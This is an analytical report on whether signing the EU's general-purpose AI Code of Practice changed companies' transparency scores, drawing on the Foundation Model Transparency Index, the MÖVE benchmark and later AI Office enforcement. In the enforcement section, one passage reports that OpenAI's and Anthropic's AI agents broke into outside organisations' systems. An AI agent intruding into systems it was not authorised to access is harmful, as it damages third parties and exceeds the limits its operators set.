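Signing the Code does not oblige a company to publish anything that earns Index points. Signatories might still publish more, because they have to compile the information and the Code encourages them to consider releasing it. If so, their scores should be higher than other companies' or decline less over time. In the December 2025 edition, signatories averaged 45.0 points and other companies 33.8. This gap is weak evidence that the Code had an effect, and Wan and colleagues do not attribute it to the Code.

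### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score | Signed the Code | Customers | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | Both | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Yes | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | Both | Company |
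| DeepSeek | 32 | No | Both | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | No | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | Both | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Yes | Both | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | Consumers | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Safety and security chapter only | Both | Index team |

The mean score was 40.69. IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition of the index. One passage in the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the paper uses the table's figures elsewhere, and only those average to 40.69.

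Companies disclosed the least about what went into their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 of 30 in the model domain and 17.8 of 36 downstream. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computation and energy used in final training, both of which are items on the Form.

### How firm the gap is

Wan and colleagues report the 11.2-point gap and note that scores vary widely within both groups. The other calculations here are not in their paper, but anyone can repeat them using its published scores.

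The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 12.9 points. The gap is smaller than that, so one this large would often appear between two groups of companies picked at random. This is only a rough guide, because the 13 companies are not a random sample. They include just seven of the 21 signatories on the Commission's list besides xAI. Microsoft, for example, signed the Code but declined to take part in the Index.

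The gap also depends on how xAI is classified. Wan and colleagues count it as a signatory, but it did not sign the transparency chapter, so here it belongs with the non-signatories. The table shows the gap under both classifications.

| Companies compared | Gap with xAI as a signatory | Gap with xAI as a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 11.2 | 18.9 |
| All except IBM | 4.1 | 11.3 |
| All except IBM and AI21 Labs | 12.1 | 18.4 |
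| The 7 that prepared their own reports | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| The 6 whose reports the Index team prepared | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| The 4 that sell mainly to businesses | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| The 7 that serve both businesses and consumers | 1.8 | 11.0 |

Moving xAI widens the overall gap to about 19 points, which is still only about 1.5 standard errors. Leaving out IBM shrinks the gap a lot, but AI21 Labs raises the other group's average in much the same way, and leaving out both companies brings the gap back to about 12 points.

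The lower rows compare companies that are more alike. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25, partly because a company can use its report to release new information. Five of the eight companies that Wan and colleagues count as signatories wrote their own reports, compared with two of the other five.

The type of customer matters even more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information about a model because they take on some of its risks. Three of the four business-focused companies signed the Code, so the type of customer could explain much of the published gap.

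The kind of customer a company serves explains less of the gap between signatories and non-signatories if xAI counts as a non-signatory. Among companies that serve both kinds of customer, this change raises the gap from about 2 points to 11. The groups are too small for the scores to establish or rule out an effect of the Code.

### Changes since 2024

A before-and-after comparison looks better for the Code, because the full signatories' scores fell less on average than those of the other companies. Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025, including all seven full signatories. Those seven averaged about 52 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. The other two, Meta and AI21 Labs, both scored at least 60 in 2024. Meta's score then fell by 29 points, and Stanford CRFM lists AI21 Labs among the companies whose scores fell by less than 10.

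But a comparison group of two companies is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the signatories' scores changed in very different ways. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14 and Mistral 37.

Some of the changes also have more obvious explanations than the Code. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2, the model scored in 2024, but not for Llama 4. The index switched from scoring a Mistral model with downloadable weights to scoring one without, and in 2025 Mistral no longer wrote its own report.

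### Which disclosures make the difference

Wan and colleagues say that most of the gap between signatories and other companies comes from the downstream domain, where only one of the 36 indicators has a close match in the Form. If work on the Form had led signatories to publish more, the gap should instead be largest on the subjects the Form covers.

The contrast is clearer in their scores for groups of indicators. Four groups, which cover data acquisition, data properties, computing resources and basic information about the model, contain 30 indicators, including most of those that match the Form. Signatories averaged 8.1 points on these 30, and the other companies averaged 8.6. Counting xAI with the other companies instead of the signatories changes the averages to 9.1 and 7.3. But IBM earned all 30 points, and without it the signatories average less than the other companies whichever group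 includes xAI.

Signatories earned 25% of the points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, while other companies earned 60%. Four of the five companies that signed no part of the Code release their models' weights, which reveal much of this information anyway. IBM is the only signatory whose scored model has open weights.

Signatories score much higher on monitoring after release and on protections for people who use or build on the model, averaging 8.5 points against 4.0 for other companies. These two groups of 12 indicators cover matters such as rewards for finding flaws, incident reporting and defences against adversarial attacks. Large companies with many business customers have reasons besides the Code to write and publish such policies.

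Mistral is the clearest example of a company whose signature is a poor guide to its public disclosure. It signed the whole Code and is the only company in the 2025 Index with headquarters in the EU, but it scored 0 of 34 on the upstream indicators. Midjourney, which did not sign, was the only other company to score zero on them.

### Why the Code had little time to work

Wan and colleagues believe the Code "has not influenced the amount of transparency measured" in 2025. The Commission published the Code in July, after companies had written their reports, and penalties were still a year away. Companies could update their disclosures in August and September, when they responded to their draft scores, so the Code could have influenced some late additions, though Wan and colleagues identify none.

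The choice of models is another reason to expect little effect. All 13 were released before August 2025, so any that were on the EU market by then fall under the later deadline of August 2027.

The Code may have affected what companies write about, even if it did not lead them to publish more. Wan and colleagues give one example. Google's latest Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from advanced models, covers harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk. The timing and wording are consistent with the Code's influence, but they quote no statement from Google that the Code was the reason. This part of the Code is also in the safety and security chapter, so the example is not evidence that the transparency chapter or the Form had an effect.

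### Public documentation measured against the Form

A German benchmark offers a more direct test because its transparency questions come from the Form. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) assessed 39 language models for use in the German public sector. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned company that produces identity documents and other secure technology.

It has 21 questions. Twenty come from the items in the Form that the AI Office can request, and the last is whether the provider has signed the Code. Two team members searched providers' websites, model cards and technical papers, and scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 42. They also ran an automated scorer built on an Anthropic model. Its scores differed from theirs on 27.4% of answers, and a team member reviewed those cases.

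Models averaged 26.9 points, or 64%. This isn't comparable with the Index's much lower average, because MÖVE gives partial credit and includes several easy questions, such as the model's version and release date. The team also deliberately read the Form's wording generously on two other questions.

Scores varied by subject much as they do in the Index. Models earned 97% of the points on architecture and basic properties, 48% on training and data, and 11.5% on computation and energy. For 33 of the 39 models, the team found no information on the energy used in training. Only 7 had full documentation of how the provider obtained and selected the data.

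Eighteen of the models come from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These models averaged 27.6 points, and the other 21 averaged 26.3. However, a provider earns two points for having signed the Code. Without those two points, the signatories' average falls to 25.6, slightly below that of the other models. The highest-scoring model, Apertus 70B, comes from Swiss AI, which has not signed the Code but designed the model with the AI Act in mind.

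| Subject | Signatories' models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computation and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

As in the Index, signatories lead on policies for using the model and trail on several technical subjects. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing "does not result in greater transparency about upstream resources". This is a little too strong for a comparison at a single point in time. The signatories' 18 models come from only four companies, and the other group contains more open-weight models, whose release involves publishing some of the information. Many of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2 from 2024, are older than the Code. The study does show that signatories were not generally publishing what the Form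 covers.

### A different EU standard

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) has little bearing on the Code because it combines the Stanford Index with Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

An automated process searched for public documentation on 50 models. Three language models then classified each item by majority vote as detailed, only mentioned or absent. The whole process cost less than $3. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of the total score, and energy use makes up 1%.

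The Atlas gives xAI about 80%, level with Anthropic and Microsoft, although xAI tied for last in the Index. The different weights probably explain part of the gap. The Atlas team also reviewed documentation for a newer model, Grok 4.1, whereas the Index scored Grok 3. The paper reports no check of its automated scores against human ones, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from scoring errors. The paper also does not compare signatories of the Code with other companies.

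### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has since started to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects them to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

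EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the requests also covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received them, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The post describes one set of requests on the safety of the most advanced models and another on copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office and had not published training data summaries. If the blog is right, the AI Office is already pressing companies on these summaries, the one document that the Act requires them to publish.

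Companies that signed the Code have still received information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. These requests may be part of the August requests, and they concern security and monitoring more than the contents of the Form.

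The AI Office has also opened a channel where downstream providers can report a model provider whose technical documentation falls short, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This could make it harder for signatories to neglect the part of the Form meant for downstream providers. But documentation that companies supply in confidence earns no Index points.

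### What later editions might show

Wan and colleagues expect the training data summary to raise later scores, and they suggest that the Code itself could raise them too. The Code encourages companies to publish their documentation, and companies may do so to be on good terms with the AI Office. The team is more confident about the summary, which companies are legally required to publish.

The summary will probably raise scores on some indicators more than others. Companies earned only 31% of the points for data acquisition in 2025, so they have much room to improve there. But a company could publish a complete summary and still miss the points on data size and languages, because the summary gives only broad size ranges and no language percentages, which is less than the Index requires.

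No 2026 edition of the Index seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate publication, repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025.

When a new edition comes out, changes on particular indicators will be more informative than the overall gap between signatories and other companies. The best evidence that the Code has an effect would be signatories starting to publish facts that the Form covers and the training data summary doesn't, such as the computation and energy used in training. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI published neither figure for their scored models. If several of them started publishing these figures while companies outside the Code did not, the evidence of an effect would be much stronger.
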